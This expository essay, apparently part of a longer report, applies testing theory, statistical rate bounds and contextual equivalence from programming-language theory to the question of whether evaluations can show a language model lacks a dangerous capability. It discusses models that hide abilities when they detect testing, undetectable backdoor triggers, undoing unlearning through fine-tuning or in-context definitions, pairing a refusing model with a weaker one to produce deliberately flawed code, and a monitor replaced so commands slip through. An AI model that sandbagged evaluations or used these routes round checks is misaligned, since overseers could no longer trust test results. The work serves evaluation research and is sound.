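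For a large language model, neither kind of limit gives a test suite small enough to run. A bare model's state is the transcript so far, so the obvious limit on the number of states is the number of possible transcripts. With 50,000 possible tokens, each extra state makes a W-method suite 50,000 times larger, compared with twice as large in the two-letter example. In a comparison with a reference model, the specification would be the reference model itself, and C would also need a separate prompt for every state of that model that behaves differently. Kocsis and colleagues derive complete suites for nondeterministic automata, so the method no longer requires determinism, but this doesn't make the suites smaller.

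In practice, evaluators make informal assumptions instead. Evaluators who use one question to represent all its paraphrases assume that a model that fails the question also fails the paraphrases. Those who test a capability in English but report a result for the model as a whole assume that the language makes no difference. Such assumptions define an unwritten fault domain, and a single counterexample shows that the model lies outside it.

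Tests can be very useful even when they guarantee nothing. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues on controllers for a speed monitor and an airbag, in which W-method suites found more faults than random testing did, even among faults outside the fault domain. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, accept that a tester can never be sure of a black-box model without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, so they aim to find bugs quickly. Their method builds a state diagram of the system from its responses and repeatedly checks the unfinished diagram for forbidden behaviour. They evaluated it on 77 models of real protocol implementations and controllers. When the full diagram could be learned, checking during learning found violations with 3.4 per cent of the queries needed to learn the whole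 diagram before checking it. On one set of hard industrial benchmarks, the method detected 94 per cent of the violations even though it could not learn the full diagram.

### Bounding the rate instead

An evaluator may be able to show that a capability rarely appears even if she cannot show that it never does. Call a response a *hit* if it shows the capability. Suppose she draws n prompts independently from a distribution, which assigns each prompt a probability of being selected, and sees no hits. If the true hit rate is p, the probability of seeing no hits is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. That upper bound equals 5 per cent when pn is ln 20, or about 3. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the hit rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no hits, this limit is about one in a thousand.

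The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If the true rate were 3/n or more, a clean result would have had at most about a 5 per cent chance. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that this model's rate is below the bound. That probability would also depend on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

The rule requires independent tests. An evaluator who produces 3,000 prompts by rewording thirty questions a hundred times each may have much less evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would give her. In the worst case, all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, so she has only thirty independent tests and the bound is about one in ten.

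Even a low rate may not be reassuring if the model is heavily used. After 10,000 tests with no hits, the upper bound on the rate is three in 10,000. If the true rate were that high and users sent a million similar prompts a day, the model would produce about 300 hits a day.

Claims about capability concern reliable success, so the rule of three is more useful when applied to one prompt at a time. If a prompt fails to elicit the capability in thirty out of thirty runs, the evaluator can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about one in ten for that prompt. Showing that one prompt does not elicit reliable success therefore takes little work, but there are many other prompts, scaffolds and settings to test. The evaluator can estimate from a random sample how common the successful ones are, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then use it every time.

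The bound also applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled. A red-teamer who adapts her prompts to the model's answers is not drawing independent samples from a fixed distribution. She may be much more likely to find a hit, but if she finds none, the 3/n bound does not apply.

### When users differ from the tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when test prompts differ from the prompts users send. The model behaves differently on certain prompts, called *triggers*, which are rare in testing but common in use. A trigger may be a secret phrase or, for a model that withholds an ability during tests, a sign that no test is under way. Triggers can also be ordinary. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that encountered little snow in testing but is used where it snows all the time.

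In this calculation, triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test prompts and at least a fraction δ of deployment prompts. Loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other prompts. The evaluator tries to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss over the prompts that users send.

The proof compares two models, a method statisticians call a two-point argument. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the evaluator receives. One is safe on every prompt. The other gives the same answers except on triggers, where it does harm, so the two deployment risks differ by at least δL. The evaluator draws m test prompts independently. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of them is a trigger. In that case her test results are the same for either model, so her risk estimate can't depend on which one she has. The distances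 from any estimate to the two risks add up to at least δL, so her average error over the coin toss is then at least δL/2.

This gives an expected error of at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ, averaged over the two models, and for at least one of them the expected error is that large. Srivastava's stated bound is half as big:

> expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor of two disappears in an intermediate step that turns the estimate into a guess about which model the evaluator has. Both bounds are valid, and Srivastava's is more cautious.

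With 10,000 tests, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the probability that no test prompt is a trigger is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. Srivastava's bound is then 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, and the direct argument gives about 0.09. Suppose the safe model has a deployment risk of 0 and the harmful model has a risk of 0.2. An evaluator who has seen no trigger and reports 0 is wrong by 0.2 if she has the harmful model. If she reports 0.1 instead, she is wrong by 0.1 whichever model she has.

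She would need ln(20)/ε tests, or about 300,000, for a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one trigger. The 3/n rule does not reveal this problem because it bounds the rate of harm only among test prompts. Her 10,000 clean tests correctly bound that rate at 0.0003, and the true rate among them is thirty times lower, but the rate among users is 0.2.

The mismatch between the two groups of prompts causes all the difficulty. If the evaluator could draw prompts from deployment, a sample of fourteen would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger.

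### Adaptive testers

A passive evaluator takes whatever prompts the distribution supplies, whereas a red-teamer chooses hers in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava has a second theorem for such *adaptive* evaluators. In its construction, a random function assigns each prompt a number between 0 and 1, and the triggers are the prompts whose number is below ε. The numbers of any m different prompts are independent of one another, so earlier answers give no clue to where the triggers are. Each new prompt has a chance of ε of being one, however the evaluator chose it, and the chance that m prompts include a trigger is at most mε. The resulting bound on her expected error, for the worst model in the class, is

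> expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the passive bound. A random function scatters triggers as thinly among users' prompts as among everyone else's, so, as Srivastava notes, the average difference in risk is only εL, not δL. The theorem therefore shows that adapting to earlier answers does not help an evaluator find thinly scattered triggers, but it does not show that a good red-teamer could overlook a serious risk.

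For that to happen, the triggers would have to be common in deployment and still hard for the red-teamer to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, models can differ in ways that no efficient method of querying can detect.

### How realistic the assumptions are

These are worst-case results. They show what an evaluator cannot rule out, but Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. How much they matter for a real evaluation depends on how well that evaluation fits their assumptions.

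One assumption of the theorems is that the harmful model matches the safe one perfectly on every prompt that is not a trigger. An extension allows the two models' outputs to overlap on triggers, but it still requires a perfect match elsewhere. Real harmful models might be detectable through small differences on ordinary prompts. But to use such a difference, the evaluator has to know what the safe model would have output, and she usually has only one of the two models.

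The assumption that the evaluator knows nothing about deployment is often too pessimistic. A company that serves a model on its own computers may have records of what people asked earlier versions. Evaluators can also guess which prompts the standard tests neglect. Someone who worries about snow can test the car in snow, which raises ε from one in a hundred thousand to nearly one. Srivastava's passive bound applies to an evaluator who does not change the distribution. But targeted testing works only for triggers somebody has thought of, and a developer who publishes a model's weights may never see how people use it.

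Black-box access is an assumption too, and a separate theorem of Srivastava's covers evaluators who can read the model's internals.

Finally, the theorems concern average harm across users, but a claim that a capability is gone has to hold against people who are looking for it. An attacker who knows a trigger will use it in every prompt, so δ is 1 for her. With the other numbers unchanged, Srivastava's passive bound then rises from 0.045 to about 0.23.

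## What does requiring equality in every context add?

So far the tester has examined a system on its own. Two components can give the same results when tested alone but different results inside a larger program, so contextual equivalence requires them to give the same results in every larger program.

### Programs with a hole

According to Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues (2024), Morris introduced contextual equivalence in 1968 to study the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. Here a context C is a program with a hole in it, and C[M] is that program with M in the hole. Two program fragments M and N are *contextually equivalent* if

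> for every context C, C[M] terminates exactly when C[N] terminates.

A context can turn other differences between programs into a difference in termination, so observing only termination can still reveal them. For example, if M returns 7 and N returns 8, the context "stop if the result is 7, otherwise loop forever" stops for M and loops for N.

A relation between programs is a *congruence* if, whenever it relates M and N, it also relates C[M] and C[N] for every context C. A developer needs a congruence to swap one component for another without retesting every program that contains it.

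Contextual equivalence is the largest congruence that relates only programs with the same observable result, where "largest" means it equates as many pairs as possible. *Bialgebraic Reasoning on Higher-Order Program Equivalence* (Goncharov, Milius and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof for the one-directional version of the relation, and the same steps work for contextual equivalence.

- It is a congruence. Suppose M and N are contextually equivalent, and some context C separates D[M] from D[N]. Then the larger context made by putting D in the hole of C separates M from N, which is a contradiction.
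- It relates only programs with the same observable result, because an empty hole is itself a context.
- It is the largest such relation. Let ~ be any other congruence that relates only programs with the same result. If M ~ N, then C[M] ~ C[N] for every C, so C[M] and C[N] have the same result. M and N are therefore contextually equivalent.

An ordinary input-output test need not give a congruence. Amadio considers a test that gives a function one input and checks whether it stops. Suppose functions A and B each ignore their input and return another function. The one from A returns whatever it receives, and the one from B loops forever when called. Both A and B stop after one input, because a function counts as a finished result, but a context that then calls the returned function separates them. Similarly, a benchmark that scores one reply to one prompt cannot detect a difference that appears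 only in the second reply.

The relation also depends on what counts as an observation. Goncharov and colleagues compare a function f with a wrapper that takes an input x and runs f on x. Suppose computing f itself never finishes. An observer who can watch any program for termination can tell the two apart, because f loops while the wrapper, already a finished function, stops. In the language they study, an observer who can watch only programs that should return true or false cannot tell them apart, because she has to supply an input to get a truth value, and then both loop.

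### Checking fewer contexts

Proving that two programs are contextually equivalent means covering infinitely many contexts. Theorists have found several ways to replace "every context" with something easier to check.

A *context lemma* shows that a restricted class of contexts can distinguish any two programs that some context can distinguish. In the calculus that Amadio uses, it is enough to apply both programs to every finite sequence of inputs, including the empty one, and compare whether they stop. Other contexts may copy the program or pass it to other functions, but they don't distinguish any more programs. The restricted class is still infinite, but it is much easier to reason about.

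Another method uses *logical relations*, which relate two functions when related inputs always lead to related outputs. Goncharov and colleagues prove that their relation is a congruence for a sample language by checking that each of the language's fifteen operations preserves it. It also relates a program that stops only to programs that stop, so two programs are contextually equivalent if it relates them in both directions. The researchers note that even a small change to the language or the observation normally requires a new relation and new, largely repetitive proofs. They try to avoid this repetition with a general construction.

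A theorist can give each program a meaning in a mathematical model, for example by interpreting programs as functions between certain sets. The model is *fully abstract* if two programs have the same meaning exactly when they are contextually equivalent. The theorist can then test equivalence by comparing the two meanings instead of reasoning about contexts.

### New features bring new contexts

All these methods work for one language at a time, and the language determines which contexts exist. Jamner, Kammer and colleagues (2025), in *Pyrosome*, illustrate this with a function that calls its argument one time more than it needs to. Here f is a function from truth values to truth values, and x is a truth value:

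> once(f, x): return f(x)
>
> twice(f, x): run f(false) and discard the result, then return f(x)

If every function in a language terminates and does nothing except return a result, no context can distinguish calling a function once from calling it twice.

Now add variables that a function can change while it runs. Neither fragment uses such a variable, but a context can:

> set n to 0; let f be the function that adds 1 to n and returns its input; run the fragment in the hole on f and true; return n

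The result is 1 with once in the hole and 2 with twice. Jamner and colleagues instead add recursion, which allows functions that never return. They choose an f that returns true on true and runs forever on false. Then once(f, true) returns true, while twice(f, true) never returns.

Selinger (2008), in *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, writes that contextual equivalence "is not stable under adding new language features". Two program fragments can stop being equivalent when a feature is added, even if neither uses it. In practice, many C library functions are written for programs with a single thread, and Selinger notes that they often fail in programs with several.

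Selinger's main example is a program fragment that checks for a function its language cannot compute. The language is PCF, a small language introduced by Dana Scott in which programs run one step at a time. The function, *parallel or*, returns true as soon as either of its two inputs is found to be true, even if the other never finishes computing. No PCF program can compute it, because a program has to start with one input and gets stuck if that input never finishes, even when the other is true.

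A PCF program can nevertheless test for parallel or. Let T be a program that takes a function g and runs it on three pairs of inputs: true and a computation that never finishes, the same two in reverse order, and false with false. T returns true if g returns true, true and false respectively, and otherwise loops forever. No PCF function passes this test, so T always loops in PCF and is contextually equivalent to a program L that loops on every input. If PCF is extended with parallel or as a built-in function, a context can pass it to the program in the hole, and T returns true while L still loops.

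The same pair shows that the standard mathematical model of PCF is not fully abstract. The model contains the parallel or function, so T and L have different meanings in it even though no PCF context separates them. Programs with the same meaning in the model are always contextually equivalent, but the converse fails.

T resembles a model with a hidden trigger that no prompt or tool can produce until somebody invents a new tool.

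Felleisen (1991) studied when a new construct is only a shorthand, in the sense that a programmer can replace each use of it locally with code in the old language. Such a construct cannot break any equivalence, because any context that uses it expands into an old context with the same behaviour. Two old fragments that no old context separates therefore remain equivalent. A feature that does break an equivalence, as the counter does, must be more than a shorthand. Ghica, Muroya and Waugh Ambridge (2019) make the related point in *Local Reasoning for Robust Observational Equivalence* that as a language becomes more expressive, its contexts can distinguish more programs.

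Jamner and colleagues avoid the instability by giving up contextual equivalence. They count two programs as equal only if the language's own rules turn one into the other, as a rule of arithmetic turns 2 + 2 into 4. A new feature adds rules and removes none, so every proved equation remains provable. Fewer programs count as equal under this definition, however. For example, the rules for ordinary function calls do not turn the program once into twice, even in the language where no context separates them.

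An evaluation that finds no sign of a capability doesn't rule out the capability appearing in new contexts. An argument based on how the model works might rule that out, if someone could supply one.

### Contexts that can read the program

The extreme case is a language whose contexts can *quote* the program in the hole, which means turning it into data that other programs can examine. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) reproduces an argument by Barendregt that no function in the lambda calculus can quote its input. Applying the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, to itself gives the identity function again. The calculus therefore treats the application and the identity function as equal, and any function must give equal results for them. But their quotations differ, because the application is the longer expression. Similarly, a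 function gives the same result for 2 + 2 as for 4, even though 2 + 2 has more symbols.

A language designer can still add quoting as a built-in operation. According to Kavvos, Wand proved in 1998 that two programs in the lambda calculus with such an operation are contextually equivalent only if they are identical apart from the names of their local variables.

To see why, take any program M and consider this context:

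> quote the program in the hole; compare the quotation, symbol by symbol, with the quotation of M; stop if they match, otherwise loop forever

The comparison is ordinary computation on data, so only quoting is needed. The context stops for M and loops for every program with a different quotation. Renaming local variables does not affect the result, because the encoding Wand used does not record their names.

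In such a language, 2 + 2 and 4 are no longer equivalent, and every simplification that a compiler might make changes the result in some context. Kavvos concludes that no useful theory of program meaning is possible for a language that can quote its own programs in this way.

The collapse occurs only when a program can recover the text of a running program. Running quoted programs does not cause it, and Kleene showed in 1936 that the lambda calculus contains a program that can run any of them. Kavvos therefore proposes a type system that keeps programs and their quotations apart, so that a program can use a quotation it receives but cannot quote a program it can only run.

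Letting contexts observe even a crude internal property of a program can break most equivalences. Ghica and colleagues mention a function in the programming language OCaml that reports how much memory a program is using. Simplifying an expression usually changes its size, so almost all basic equivalences fail when contexts can call this function.

### Attackers who work below the source language

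Programmers usually write in a source language, and a compiler translates their programs into a lower-level target language that a machine can run. Abadi pointed out in the late 1990s that an attacker may write code in the target language, where the source language's rules no longer apply.

Suppose a source language has private variables, which no outside code can read. One component stores 1 in a private variable, another stores 2, and neither ever uses the number. The two components are contextually equivalent in the source language. After compilation, the number is in memory, where machine code running alongside the component can read it.

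A compiler is *fully abstract* if two source programs are contextually equivalent exactly when their compiled versions are. If the compiler translates programs correctly, any difference between two source programs also appears after compilation. The hard part is ensuring that compilation creates no new differences. In 2019, Patrignani and colleagues surveyed attempts to do this. One approach adds checks wherever outside code can enter, and another relies on hardware that keeps outside code away from private memory. Both restrict what the attacker's contexts can do.

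Jamner and colleagues require a compiler to preserve only the equations that follow from the source language's rules, so their proofs still hold when somebody extends either language. This requirement does not cover the two private numbers, which are equivalent only because no source context can read them.

A similar gap exists when a developer tests a model through a chat interface and then publishes its weights. The interface labels each message with its author, and the model writes its whole reply. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the labels or write the first words of the reply, and so give the model contexts that the interface did not allow. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict contexts by accepting only properly formed messages.

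### From access to contexts

These results suggest that the access somebody has to a model corresponds to the contexts in which she can place it. This correspondence is inferred from the theory of programming languages and is not a theorem about models.

| Access | What a context can do | Closest programming feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat interface | send messages and read replies | calling a function |
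| Interface with live tools | supply functions that record calls or change something | stored variables, such as a counter |
| Fine-tuning service | change the weights without showing them | rewriting a program without quoting it |
| Published weights | read, copy, edit and run the model | quoting, and running quoted programs |

The correspondence works well for agents. Suppose a user asks two agents about the weather in Lima. The first sends "Lima" to a weather service. The second sends the user's home address, discards the reply, and then sends "Lima". During testing, the evaluators replace the service with a stand-in that returns fixed replies and keeps no records. A grader who reads only the final answers cannot tell the agents apart, just as no context in the terminating language separates once from twice. In deployment, the service keeps a log, so the second agent has disclosed the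 user's address to someone else.

An evaluator can use the same trick deliberately. Kavvos describes a function that records the largest input another program passes to it. This reveals something about how that program works that can't be seen in its results. A test tool that logs every request would do the same for an agent.

When weights are published, Wand's theorem is a reason not to make the class of contexts too large. Two models can differ by a single rounding error and behave identically for every practical purpose, but a program that compares their weights will tell them apart. Like renaming variables in a program, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but not the function the network computes.

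A stricter grader does not solve this problem. If the tested model M and the reference model R have different weights, a context C can contain the answer to a dangerous question and print it only when it recognises M's weights. A grader who only marks answers right or wrong sees a correct answer from C[M] and none from C[R], although M contributed only its identity. So if K contains every program that can read weights, the claim of *no head start* is false whenever the weights of M and R differ at all.

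K therefore has to be smaller. Ghica and colleagues similarly admit only contexts of certain shapes, because they work in a language flexible enough to allow very strange ones. An evaluator could admit only fixed training recipes, applied in the same way to M and R. That seems too lenient, because an attacker who has downloaded the weights can study them before choosing a method.

A better rule might be to admit only contexts that somebody without the capability could write. This excludes the context with the stored answer, since anyone who could write it would have no need of M. It still admits a procedure that an attacker designs after studying the weights. The rule doesn't draw a sharp line, however, because a fine-tuning set of a thousand worked solutions also contains part of the capability. Fine-tuning R on the same set shows how much of the result came from the data.

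The claim of *no head start* also requires an observer who counts how much training each model needs. Accattoli and colleagues explain that if an observer counts every step of a computation, a program is no longer equivalent to the same program one step later. They instead count only the steps in which the program and its context interact, and prove that the resulting relation is again compatible with computation. For a model, a natural counterpart is to count the examples that a fine-tuning procedure supplies rather than the time it takes, which also depends on the hardware and the efficiency of the code.

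### Where the analogy strains

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, applies contextual equivalence to a different question about AI systems: when is an AI "personality clone" indistinguishable from the person it copies? The judge who questions them serves as the context. Limiting the conversation to k exchanges gives a series of equivalences that become stricter as k grows. Contextual equivalence is the limit of this series, which no real experiment reaches.

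Brunet measures how well a judge can distinguish the two as |2 × accuracy − 1|, and defines indiscernibility as 1 minus this number. If a judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, indiscernibility is 1. If a judge is always wrong, indiscernibility is 0, because anyone could identify the clone by reversing the verdicts.

The result depends on whether an experimenter averages the scores across judges or reports the score for the best one. If two strangers are right 50 per cent of the time and the person's spouse is right 90 per cent of the time, the average indiscernibility is about 0.73, but for the spouse alone it is 0.2. For a dangerous capability, the best judge matters more, because one successful attacker is enough.

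Brunet calls the comparison a disciplined analogy, not a theory, and points out that contextual equivalence is a yes-or-no relation while a clone's resemblance to a person comes in degrees. Brunet's judges all work by interacting with the system, but a judge who could read weights would recognise the clone at once, because a person has no weights.

The problem of degrees is just as serious for capabilities, because a context can magnify a gap too small for the observer to notice. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 99 per cent of the time and another 98 per cent, with independent errors. An observer who misses gaps of up to two percentage points cannot tell them apart. But if a scaffold needs a hundred correct steps in a row, the first model succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and the second about 13 per cent. Approximate equality is therefore not a congruence, although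 a scaffold that calls the model only a few times cannot enlarge a small gap very much.

Randomness by itself is less of an obstacle. The proof that contextual equivalence is the largest congruence still works if "terminates exactly when" is replaced with "terminates with the same probability as".

The lack of a language with a precise semantics is harder to repair. Goncharov and colleagues could prove a statement about every context because a grammar lists all the ways to build one, and rules determine what each construct does. A scaffold written in an ordinary programming language has such a grammar, but the model it calls has no rules that predict its reply to a prompt, so in practice one has to run the model to find out. The arithmetic of fine-tuning is exact, but nobody can generally derive from it which abilities a model will have afterwards.

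The class of contexts also has no fixed boundary, because people keep inventing new prompting methods, tools and training procedures. A developer who serves a model can retest it when a new method appears and block the method if necessary. Once the weights are public, the developer can still retest the model but cannot block the method on other people's copies.

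## When does a passed test carry over to new prompts and tools?

Suppose the tested model M and the reference model R give each possible reply to each possible prompt with the same probability. Any program that only calls the model then behaves the same way with M as with R, even if nobody has written that program yet. A developer who knows that the probabilities match therefore does not have to retest M in each new scaffold of this kind.

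We can show this one call at a time. Before the first call, the program has received nothing from the model, so it chooses its first prompt in the same way for both M and R. M and R answer that prompt with the same probabilities. The next prompt depends on the reply, the program's own instructions and its tools, so it also has the same distribution in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every later call. A new tool makes no difference, because its results can reach the model only as part of a later prompt.

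A program that "only calls" the model does not read or change its weights, or measure how long its replies take. The argument also assumes that the model, unlike the assistant with the private note, keeps no memory between calls except what the program puts in the prompt.

### Small differences add up

Two separately trained models will almost never match exactly. The usual measure of their difference on one prompt is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of replies. If M prints "yes" with probability 0.62 and R with probability 0.60, and both otherwise print "no", the distance is 0.02.

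We can draw the two replies together so that they rarely differ. We pick a random number between 0 and 1, and let M print "yes" if it is below 0.62 and R print "yes" if it is below 0.60. Each model still prints "yes" with its original probability, and the replies differ only when the number falls between 0.60 and 0.62. A similar pairing exists for any two distributions: if their distance is at most ε, the paired replies differ with probability at most ε.

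Now suppose the distance is at most ε on *every* prompt, and let C be a program that makes at most n calls. Run one copy of C with M and another with R, giving both copies the same random choices and the same tool results for as long as they behave alike. While all the replies so far agree, both copies send the same prompt, so the next replies differ with probability at most ε. The probability that they differ anywhere in n calls is therefore at most nε. If they never differ, the two runs are identical, so for any outcome, such as success at a task,

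> |Pr(C[M] succeeds) − Pr(C[R] succeeds)| ≤ nε

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 calls, the bound is 0.1, so if R always fails at the task in this program, M succeeds at most one time in ten. With 10,000 calls the bound is 1, which is no restriction. A slightly tighter bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.095 for 1,000 calls and 0.63 for 10,000. No general bound can be smaller, because if M adds a certain word to its replies with probability ε and R never does, a program that watches for the word over n calls tells the two apart with exactly this probability.

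Here ε refers to whole replies. If it refers to single tokens, n has to count tokens, and a distance of 0.0001 per token can add up to 0.05 over a 500-token reply. An agent that writes a million tokens would need a distance of at most one in ten million per token to keep the bound at 0.1. Evaluators are unlikely to have a proof that two trained networks are this close, and sampling cannot provide one because the condition covers every prompt.

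### Why a small average is not enough

An evaluation more often estimates an average difference over a set of test prompts. Suppose that M and R agree perfectly on 9,999 out of 10,000 equally likely prompts, and that on the last one M always gives a dangerous answer that R never gives. The average distance is 0.0001, the same as before. But a program that sends the last prompt can distinguish the two models in a single call, and the prompts a program sends need not follow the evaluator's distribution.

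By the same proof, the nε bound holds if the average distance is ε on the prompts that the program sends when it runs with R. The replies can first differ at a given call only if they agreed until then, so the program sends the same prompt at that call as it would with R. An evaluator who has both models could run the program with R, collect the prompts and measure the average distance on them. Her result would apply to this program, used in this way, and she would have to repeat the measurement for any other program.

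A scaffold can unintentionally change the prompts. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and merges the results. It lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points.

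When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model received an open-ended question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching otherwise identical questions between the two formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras graded the two formats by different methods, so some of that change may come from the grading.

The pooled figure also averaged out large changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These benchmarks measure how models usually behave rather than what they can do, but a scaffold that rewrites questions could also change the result of a capability test.

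### Safety properties in every context

More carries over if the only question is whether something bad *can* happen, however rarely. In *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties*, van Glabbeek (2010) asked when one process can replace another in any system without breaking a safety property. Here a safety property is a set of forbidden action sequences, and a process satisfies it if it can perform none of them.

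A *precongruence* is the one-way version of a congruence. If process q is an acceptable replacement for process p, then C[q] is an acceptable replacement for C[p] in every context C. Van Glabbeek's contexts can run processes side by side, hide some of their actions, and rename actions depending on what has happened so far. Among the precongruences that preserve all safety properties, the coarsest is the one that allows the most replacements. He proves that it allows q to replace p exactly when every trace of q is also a trace of p.

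In one direction of the proof, q has only traces that p has, so p can perform any forbidden sequence that q can. This remains true in every context because the traces of a combined system depend only on the traces of its parts. The converse follows from the property that forbids exactly the sequences p cannot perform. Since p satisfies this property, an acceptable q must satisfy it too, so q has only traces that p has.

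Conversely, if replacing p with q would be unsafe in some context, q has a trace that p lacks even outside any context. The theorem still holds after adding every operator from three standard process languages, whereas adding parallel-or to PCF made some previously equivalent programs no longer equivalent.

The resulting order reverses the may-testing order, because when "success" marks a catastrophe, a process is better if it can pass fewer tests.

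The theorem is of little use for a bare language model, because ordinary sampling makes every sequence of tokens possible. It is more useful for hard limits around a model, such as a wrapper that lets an agent issue only the commands on a list. If a developer deletes a command from the list and changes nothing else, a system that was safe with the old wrapper is also safe with the new one.

This guarantee depends on what contexts can do, and van Glabbeek's processes do not include time. Suppose a scaffold runs each command unless a second model objects within ten seconds, and somebody replaces that second model with one that never replies. The replacement has fewer traces, yet the scaffold now runs commands that the old model would have stopped. In a theory without clocks, it is always possible for the ten seconds to run out before the old model objects, so the original system already counts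 as unsafe.

Comparing traces is not enough for liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. The process 0 has only the empty trace, so it is a safe replacement for anything, but it never serves coffee. Even equal traces are not enough, because the customer who put a coin into a.b + a.c could get only tea. Van Glabbeek proves that a replacement preserves every liveness property in every context exactly when it adds no failures, no infinite traces and no *divergences*, which are points where a process can run forever without a visible action. Once a process might diverge, whatever it could do afterwards does not count in the comparison. This is the order given by must testing. A developer needs only the safety result to exclude a dangerous action, but needs the liveness result to rely on a monitor to raise an alarm.

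### An ignorant model with the answer in front of it

All these results compare one system with another, so they place no limit on what R itself can do when a program gives it the right documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on filtered data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts of biology papers, taken from a public dataset that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Each question was meant to have one answer that experts would know without the abstract, and to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

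The filtered model scored close to random guessing when tested closed-book, but almost as well as the baseline model trained on unfiltered data when tested open-book. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap arose because the best answers draw on both the prompt and what a model already knows.

They also tried a second defence, Circuit-Breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on text about the unwanted topic while preserving them on other text. Filtered models with this extra training resisted answering correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt. In this context they were safer than the filtered model alone, although an observer could easily tell the two apart. None of the defences held when the researchers first fine-tuned the models, as an attacker with access to the weights could, and then supplied the abstracts.

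The open-book test is easy for the model. It simulates a search tool that always returns only the right document, and the questions require little more than reading. The result shows that a filtered model can use a fact it has just been given, but not that it could find the relevant papers and combine them into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues also note that when a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, which limits how much help the model adds. They see a possible benefit for developers who keep their weights private, since they could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

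Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that the problem remains even if the context does not contain the answer. Their example defines animals by simple features. A cat has an ear, an eye and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still knows about cats and still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras. A user who writes that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat therefore restores the model's ability to reason about tigers.

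They call this *ununlearning*. It applies even to a model retrained from scratch without any mention of tigers, which is the best result unlearning could achieve. Removing the features as well would stop it, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect these filters to be imperfect because the same request can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

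This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its strength depends on the capability. The model must retain all the parts and reason well enough to put them together. The user must also be able to supply the definition, and someone who can define a tiger already knows something about tigers. A long expert explanation might not count under the rule that K should admit only contexts that a person without the capability could write. Expert text that a search tool adds to the prompt would count, because the user doesn't have to understand it.

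### Other models as part of the context

A program can call several models, so the context of one model may include another. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who reads the transcript so far, sends a prompt to a model she chooses, and repeats this up to a fixed number of times. She succeeds if any reply has the harmful property she wants.

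In one study, an attacker has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that is more willing but less able. The strong model does the difficult part of a task, which looks harmless by itself, and the weak model does the easy, harmful part. One set of 300 tasks required working code with a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B succeeded on about 3 per cent when it did both parts, and Claude 3 Opus succeeded on none. When Opus did the difficult part and Llama did the harmful part, they succeeded on 43 per cent.

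We can treat this procedure as a context C that includes Llama and has a hole for the model that does the difficult part. C succeeds about 3 per cent of the time with Llama in the hole and 43 per cent with Opus, although Opus never has to produce anything harmful. Testing Opus only for harmful replies would miss its contribution.

The size of the effect varied with the model paired with Opus. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24 per cent of the tasks alone and on 50 per cent with Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4 per cent with the same help. GPT-4 judged the results and another model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates may be inaccurate, but the judge is unlikely to explain a jump from 3 to 43 per cent.

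Refusals by Opus did not block this route, and unlearning might not either. The difficult part of the task requires general skill, and a reference model that never saw the dangerous material may have just as much of that skill. Jones and colleagues also point out that any new model release can create a combination that did not exist when the developer ran the tests.

### More computation and different scaffolds

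A user can also get more out of a fixed model by letting it work for longer. If M matches R on every prompt, extra work helps both equally, so the claim that M gives *no head start* to programs that only call the model still holds. The claim that the capability is *out of reach* may no longer hold, because both models might succeed with the larger budget.

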